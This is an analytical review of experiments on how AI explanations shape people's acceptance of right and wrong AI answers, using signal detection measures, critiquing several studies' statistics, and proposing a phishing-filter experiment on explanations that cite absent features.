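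False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of the AI's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, a third of the answers they accept will be wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, false trust falls to about 5 per cent, although people are no better at spotting errors. We therefore can't compare false trust between studies with different error rates.

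None of these rates shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Someone who already believed that a message was legitimate may accept the filter's verdict without relying on it at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we can't infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for the cases where person and AI disagree:

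Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A study needs to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than lists of features did, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation did.

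Asking people for a first decision may make them less willing to change their minds, because they have already committed themselves. A study that compares randomly assigned groups does not need to ask for one. The groups should be alike on average, so a difference in acceptance larger than chance would produce must come from the explanation.

### Better judgement or more acceptance

If people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, they may simply have become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals among noise, separates this tendency from the ability to tell right from wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to catch an AI system's errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to study how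 people respond to AI advice, with these formulas:

d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero if they accept both equally often, and it grows as they get better at telling the two apart. The bias, c, is negative if people lean towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

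Suppose people who see only a filter's verdicts accept 69 per cent of the right ones and 31 per cent of the wrong ones. Their d′ is about 1 and their c is 0. With an explanation, they accept 84 per cent of the right verdicts and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Their d′ is still about 1, but c has fallen to −0.5. The explanation has made them more likely to accept verdicts, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

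If the filter is right nine times in ten, this change raises the share of correct decisions from 69 to 81 per cent. If it is right only half the time, the share falls from 69 to 67 per cent. Berger and colleagues also find that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. So a negative c is not always a fault, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

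Berger and colleagues calculate both measures only from cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so their values cannot be compared with values based on every answer.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the same formulas to answer a different question. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, and a "hit" meant detecting a theme that was there, not accepting a right answer from the AI. AI recommendations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them needed less evidence to say a theme was present.

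A phishing study should calculate both versions of d′ and c. If a participant calls every message phishing, and half the filter's right verdicts and half its wrong ones are "phishing", the participant accepts half of each, so d′ and c for acceptance are both zero. The bias towards "phishing" appears only in the version based on the messages themselves.

### Arguments for an answer, and for and against it

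Palod and colleagues assigned people to five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, that the language model DeepSeek R1 had given to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were chosen at random.

One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards, so they were not a record of how R1 reached its answer.

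In the next table, the columns for false trust and acceptance of right answers come from the paper. The other three columns are calculated from its percentages, and the paper does not report d′ or c.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
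| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

For the one-sided argument, z is 0.67 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 0.67 − 0.21 = 0.46 and a c of −½ × (0.67 + 0.21) = −0.44. The paper's tables differ by about a percentage point on some rates, apparently because they count slightly different numbers of people. Using the other figures, the d′ of the answer-only group would be 0.16 instead of 0.19.

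People who saw a one-sided argument accepted right answers 14 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and wrong answers 5 points more often. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more willing to accept answers in general. Showing arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell them apart slightly more, and hardly changed their overall willingness to accept answers. The reasoning trace had much the same effect as the one-sided argument. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the difference between the trace and the two-sided arguments, because people were right 60.4 per cent of the time with either.

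Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support "only", since d′ was higher with every kind of explanation than without one, and highest with the reasoning trace. They also write that only people who saw both sides accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. But people who saw the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

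People's opinions of how helpful an explanation is are a poor substitute for these measures. In 83 per cent of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 per cent for the reasoning trace. Yet R1 generated the trace on the way to its answer, while another model wrote the argument. People who saw the one-sided argument also accepted the most wrong answers.

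### Did explanations raise false trust or lower it?

Palod and colleagues report that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But by their own definition of false trust, the group that saw only the answer had the highest rate, at 47.3 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That may well be true, but it would mean that the explanations helped participants judge the answers.

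The contradiction comes from the choice of measure. Imagine that people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. When they see only the answer, they accept 61 of the right ones and 53 of the wrong ones, so about 46 per cent of the 114 answers they accept are wrong. When they also see a one-sided argument, they accept 75 and 58, so about 44 per cent of 133 are wrong. The argument leads them to accept 5 more wrong answers but 14 more right ones, so wrong answers make up a smaller share of those they accept.

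These figures therefore support the claim that "explanations raised false trust" only in the sense that people accepted more wrong answers, since the share of accepted answers that were wrong did not rise. The number matters most when each wrong answer accepted does serious harm, as when someone types a password into a fraudulent site. The share matters to someone deciding how far to rely on the answers they have accepted. Researchers should say which measure they mean before they see the results.

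### What groups of 25 can show

All these differences are uncertain. The percentages imply that each group had 23 to 25 people, who together judged at most 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval for false trust runs from 38 to 57 per cent in the answer-only group and from 32 to 50 per cent for people who saw both sides. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives an interval of about −0.2 to 0.9 for the rise in d′ from 0.19 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with no improvement.

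The paper's statistical tests compare each group only with the one that saw arguments for and against. People who saw only the answer were significantly less accurate than that group, and people who saw a one-sided argument accepted significantly more wrong answers. The claim about increased false trust depends on comparing one-sided arguments with the answer alone, which the tests do not do.

The task was also very different from classification by features. The explanations were mostly worked solutions, which a reader with some knowledge could check line by line, whereas a list of features has no steps to check. An argument against an answer also differs from an absent feature. In the paper's example, the case against a correct answer lists mistakes that someone might make in the calculation. The study shows how to measure the effect of an explanation, but it provides no direct evidence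 about citing absent features.

### Testing explanations with and without absent features

A researcher could test that directly with four randomly assigned groups who judge the same messages. The study would need a filter with more features than ours. For a message like our example, the groups might see the following:

| Group | What people see with the message |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Phishing." |
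| Two present features | "Phishing. It asks for your password, and its link does not match the sender." |
| Two present and two absent | The same, followed by "It does not use your name, and it does not come from a sender you know." |
| Four present features | The same first two features, followed by "It threatens to close your account, and it has an unexpected attachment." |

The last group, which saw four present features, is needed for a fairer comparison because adding absent features also makes an explanation longer and gives more reasons. If people who saw two present and two absent features were compared only with people who saw two present ones, any difference might be due to length.

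Each person could judge 16 messages, four of each kind: phishing that the filter flags, phishing that it misses, genuine messages that it passes and genuine messages that it flags. The filter is then wrong half the time, whether its verdict is "phishing" or "legitimate". For a "legitimate" verdict, the absent features would be warning signs that the message lacks, as in "It does not ask for your password."

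Before the study, the researcher should use removal and insertion tests to check that every cited feature affected the filter's score. This includes features cited for wrong verdicts, where the explanation should give the real reasons for the mistake. The features in the two longer explanations should also have similar effects on the score, so that one group does not get stronger reasons than the other.

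People would judge whether the filter's verdict on each message is right and receive a small payment for each correct judgement. The main result would be the difference in d′ between the two groups that see four features. If d′ is higher in the group shown absent features, those features help people judge the verdicts. For example, someone might learn that the filter flagged a shop's newsletter partly because it didn't use their name, remember that the shop never uses names, and reject the verdict. If d′ is the same but c is lower, citing absences only makes people more likely to accept the verdicts.

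The study would need about 160 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′, and more once we allow for the similarity between one person's judgements. A questionnaire about trust should come after the last message, so that its questions can't influence the judgements.

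## What studies find about trust and reliance

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), the larger of two recent meta-analyses, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability is therefore associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). The analysis concerns what people say about AI systems, not what they do with them.

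The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and the results of individual studies vary widely. Chance does not explain about 78 per cent of this variation. If the paper's estimate of the variation is right, the true correlation in most settings is between 0 and 0.4. Such a wide range is unsurprising, because the 90 studies cover topics from interface design to data governance.

### What a correlation with trust leaves open

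A correlation between explainability and trust can't establish Atf and Lewis's claim that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". For example, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan found that those who thought an AI system's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. Finding the results explainable may have led them to trust the system, but those who already trusted it may have rated its results as more explainable, or a general liking for technology could have produced both attitudes.

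The correlation also does not account for whether the system deserved trust. A study in which clear explanations made people trust a bad mail filter would count towards a positive correlation in the same way as one with a good filter. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result is weak evidence of which answers people accepted.

Results from clinicians are just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease trust, depending on the explanation. One of the five had only ten participants, and all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. In an experiment with 41 medical practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept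 the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested progressively more detailed explanations on 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians judged whether ultrasound images of breast tissue were healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis, then its probabilities, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas marked with high or low confidence, with ten images at each stage. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of practice or fatigue.

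The researchers also analysed trust by the AI's confidence rather than by the level of explanation. Confidence below 90 per cent lowered trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with the stage that showed no probabilities. Higher confidence raised it by 0.10 points. The paper's abstract says that high scores "substantially increased trust", but this increase could be due to chance.

The paper reports that clinicians became less accurate when the AI was confident, and attributes this to over-reliance. This claim probably rests on a misprint. The paper's table gives a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). If both p-values were right, the standard error for low confidence would be about 30 times that for high confidence. If the p-values were swapped, the standard errors would be almost equal, at 3.6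 and 3.7 points. The significant fall would then be for the low-confidence images, which may simply have been harder to diagnose.

### How much explanations add to the AI's answer

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how many cases people classified correctly. People who had both the AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who had the AI's answer alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

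A randomly chosen person from the group with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer.

Even 0.09 may overstate the gain over the AI's answer alone. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises when, for example, researchers drop many participants from the analysis or don't describe how they assigned people to groups. The gain averaged 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowers the overall gain to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. In comparisons with people who had no AI, however, the low-risk studies found the larger gains.

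The type of explanation made no significant difference:

| Type of explanation | Gain over the AI's answer alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm, so the three types may not be equally good. Explanations based on absent features are closest to counterfactuals, but that category also includes "anchors", which describe changes that would leave the prediction the same, and counterfactuals that remove features.

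Counterfactuals can still inspire more trust than attributions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 118 people saw either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of attribution. Those who saw counterfactuals reported more trust, satisfaction and understanding. The participants were not medical experts. Every group also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactuals are better than giving the AI's answer alone.

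The same review reports a test with doctors that matches Haag's overall result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons were 82.5 per cent accurate when they read brain scans without help, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

Haag's analysis measures accuracy, so it can't show whether people judged the AI's advice better or just accepted it more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is a clear example of this problem. Its experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so nobody could have relied on the AI too much. An X-ray experiment in Rosenbacke's review has a similar limit. Marking the relevant area helped physicians without specialist training in radiology but not radiologists,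 and according to the paper's title, the benefit came from correct advice.

A pooled gain close to zero could mean that explanations rarely affect people, or that they increase acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. To tell which, we need experiments that report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

### Taking an explanation as a sign of competence

One account of over-reliance is that people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the system is competent. If so, an explanation should make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, even if they hardly read it.

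*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. In an online experiment, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they looked at a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, and made a prediction. They then saw the AI's answer and chose again. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw how much each feature had counted, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

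When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds that they switched to its answer were 6.5 times as high with the text, and 4.9 times as high with the chart, as with no explanation. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 30 per cent of people switched without an explanation, odds 6.5 times as high would mean that about 74 per cent switched with the text. The 6.5 estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 22, and applies to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the paper's figures imply odds about 1.8 times as high with the text as with no explanation.

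The next table shows how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns, discrimination (d′) and bias (c), are calculated from those percentages.

| Explanation and experience of AI | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including those with no explanation | 48% | 34% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Text, no experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 | −0.68 |
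| Text, some experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Bar chart, some experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

People new to AI who read the text followed the AI about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong, which is consistent with their taking the text as a sign of competence. Experienced people who saw the bar chart did no better, switching to wrong answers slightly more often than to right ones.

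Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences between subgroups, and they planned the analysis only after seeing the data. They also collected the data in two rounds, each with a different AI. The groups with no explanation and with highlighting came from the first round, and the groups with text and charts came from the second. Some of the apparent effect of the format could be due to the change of AI.

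In the second round, the researchers tested attention by hiding an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent did not follow it. This is limited evidence that people don't read explanations, because the case was the easiest in the set. Everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

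The highlighting contained the same kind of information as the text but had no significant effect on switching. If people took any explanation as a sign of competence, the highlighting should have affected switching too, though perhaps fluent text impresses them more than coloured cells in a table. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one-sided arguments also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but they improved people's judgement somewhat too, and a mere sign of competence would not explain that improvement.

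### The cost of checking

Another account is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. In the student experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's answer when it agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. A study of 24 physicians and pharmacists in Rosenbacke's review found that some skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant, while others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In the breast cancer study, clinicians reported more stress when the tumour's location was marked, but they didn't find the task more mentally demanding.

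On this account, an explanation can reduce checking by being too long to bother with or by looking like a substitute for the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the second. In the study, 208 people assessed an AI system that labelled claims true or false, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each person saw eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

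One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on. The paper reports the acceptance rates below, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
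|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, and the d′ values were almost identical. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. People still rated the explanation of the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement the third group saw.

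The explanations led people to check less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83 per cent opened all of it, compared with 57 per cent of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55 per cent of those given an explanation of the uncertainty. This supports the idea that people use an explanation in place of the evidence, but not the further claim that they then accept more wrong answers. One document may often have been enough to judge the claim, or the explanation may have summarised the evidence well enough.

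People probably check evidence more when it is easy to open. In earlier studies that put sources behind links, people followed the links only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Here the documents opened inside the page, and only three of the 208 people never looked at any. The instructions may also have encouraged people to look, because they asked them to judge whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use.

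Warren, Shklovski and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence documents enabled people to assess the AI's output successfully, whatever explanation they saw. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group without the documents.

The paper's figures on trust also seem inconsistent. It reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice across all participants, but correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups. Negative correlations in every group could produce a positive one overall only if the groups differed widely in both trust and reliance, and the paper found no such differences. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign, so the 0.425 is not safe to rely on.

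### Giving the reader something to check

Perhaps an explanation helps only when the reader can use it to check whether the answer is right, as with the worked solutions in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Knowing that grades counted twice as much as debts doesn't help the reader do this.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,440 decisions made in a quiz tournament by teams drawn from 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. Players can check such an explanation against the question.

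The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Explanations seem to have played a small part in this. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what teams said when they revised their answers. The teams followed agreement between the AI systems in 54.8 per cent of cases and their own knowledge in 35 per cent, and cited an explanation in 4.4 per cent.

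The players also paid attention to the wrong qualities in the explanations. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested which predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that people would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer. People were more influenced by quotations and by wording that resembled the question. Grounding the answer in evidence was the only quality that ranked high on both lists.

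In this observational study, the researchers did not decide who saw which explanation. AI systems that cite clues may also be better at answering, or may cite more clues when the question is easy. The players were also experts, and the task was to answer questions, not to classify. The finding is a good reason to run an experiment on explanations that cite evidence.

When an explanation lists features, people may be able to confirm that a feature is present without being able to tell whether the verdict is right. In the student experiment, everyone could check the features cited in the chart against the grades and debts in the table, but the table didn't show whether the AI had given those features the right weight or whether the student would drop out. In the fact-checking experiment, the documents bore directly on whether the claim was true. One participant in that experiment wrote, "Sometimes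 by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." That participant had both the explanation and the evidence, so a mismatch between them could reveal a mistake.

A reader can easily confirm "It does not use your name" by looking at the greeting. But a missing name doesn't prove that the verdict is right, since a genuine newsletter may not use the reader's name either. A reader who feels that they have checked the explanation may then trust the verdict more than they should. This is a guess about explanations that cite absent features, and none of these experiments tested it.

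The results fit the third account best, though not perfectly. Text that people could not use to test the answer made newcomers more likely to accept it but did not improve their judgement. People corrected more mistakes when they had clues they could compare with the question. The main exception is the fact-checking experiment, where explanations that referred to specific evidence did not improve judgement. Everyone could read that evidence for themselves, so the explanations may have added nothing.

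### Asking people to decide first

If people accept an AI's answers too readily, we can ask them to decide for themselves before they see its answer. Spillner and colleagues summarise three experiments on this. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think, including one that asks for a decision first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked these designs less. Green and Chen reported in 2019 that people working with an AI were more accurate when they decided first. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

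Agreeing less with an AI helps only when the AI is wrong. In the student experiment, where participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's answer, they switched to its wrong answers in 34 per cent of cases but rejected its right ones in 52 per cent. Those who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Participants' final answers were right 72.3 per cent of the time. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, so accepting all its answers would have scored 73.3 per cent.

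When people answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, the suggestion can also confirm their answer, even if it is wrong. In the quiz, when one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. If the players had not answered first, they would have seen two conflicting suggestions and no majority.

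Neither study shows how much of the under-reliance came from having people decide before they saw the AI's answer. In the quiz, no teams saw the AI's answers straight away. Spillner and colleagues had a group of 150 people who did, but left it out of their analysis because they could not tell when those people had changed their minds. They could still have compared how often the two groups' final answers were right.

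Whether the trade is worth making depends on the task. A mail filter that is right about 99 messages in 100 is usually more reliable than its user's first impression, and nobody would want to classify every message before opening it. It may make sense to ask users for a decision only at a risky moment, such as when they are about to type a password into a page linked from a message. None of these studies tested this.

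### Showing doubt, evidence and past mistakes

A system can also indicate when it is unsure. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those it gave with low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones, so in this experiment the AI's certainty gave people no information about which verdicts were correct.

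An AI system's confidence scores help only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about nine times in ten. In the quiz, the scores were not calibrated, and teams that revised an answer because of them were right 52.3 per cent of the time. On one question, a system gave the wrong answer, "carbon", with 93 per cent confidence, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87 per cent.

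Explaining the uncertainty in words did no better. People who read these explanations relied on fewer wrong verdicts than people who read explanations of the verdict, but also on fewer right ones, and neither difference was significant. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing or contradictory.

Putting evidence where people can see it is more promising because it at least gets them to look at it. Presenting arguments on both sides also did well in a small experiment by Palod and colleagues. Interval counterfactuals led people to choose a model's estimate more often, but the results didn't show that people had learned when to choose it.

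Practice may also help. When the AI systems in the quiz disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time in early rounds and 75 per cent in late ones. But quiz players soon find out which answer was right, while someone who deletes a genuine message because a filter flagged it may never learn of the mistake. A mail system would have to show users its past errors to give them similar experience.

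The clinicians in the study of skipped explanations helped design several further remedies that remain proposals, including an extra step to confirm a decision, suggestions that challenge the user's habits, and training. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the more radical argument that experts should test and certify what AI systems can do instead of producing explanations after the fact. With certification, users would know how often a filter is right, but they would still have to decide which of today's messages it got wrong.

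### Real reasons and missing features

The most direct test of whether faithfulness matters to users is to keep the AI's classifications the same and vary whether the explanations are true. None of the experiments above did this cleanly. Haag could not compare studies by the validity of their explanations, partly because most studies didn't report the necessary measures.

The two rounds of the student experiment happened to differ in whether the explanations were faithful to a model. The first round had no real model. The researchers decided in advance what the AI would answer, then worked backwards to find how well each feature fitted that answer, so the highlighting was not faithful to anything. In the second round, they calculated the text and charts from an actual model. These explanations persuaded more people, but they also differed in format, so we can't tell whether their faithfulness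 contributed.

The other was Palod and colleagues' experiment, in which the model that gave the answers produced the reasoning trace and a different model wrote the one-sided argument. People judged slightly better with the trace, but the groups were small, and the two kinds of text also differed in length and style. A trace is not necessarily a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

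A cleaner experiment could use a mail filter. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a shop's newsletter because the greeting has no name and the link goes through a marketing company. One group of users would see these real reasons. Another would see equally long reasons that sound more convincing but that the filter gives no weight, such as a threatening tone and an urgent deadline. If the real reasons help people notice that the filter is wrong, the first group should have a higher d′. If both groups accept the verdict equally often, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

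The false reasons would have to fit the message, or people would reject them at a glance. For example, a newsletter offering a discount until midnight does contain a deadline, so the explanation could correctly list the deadline as a feature of the message but misstate its effect on the filter. Users couldn't detect this by reading the message, so the researcher would have to test the explanations on the filter first.

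None of these experiments compared explanations that cite absent features with explanations that cite only present ones. Haag's categories don't separate the two, since a counterfactual can add or remove a feature, and a list of important features can include an absent one if it receives credit relative to the baseline. The student experiment explained the AI's answers with values from a table in which every student had an entry for every feature, and the fact-checking explanations pointed to passages in documents. Other experiments may have made the comparison, but these don't show whether adding "it does not use your name" to "it asks for your password" would help anyone judge the filter better.
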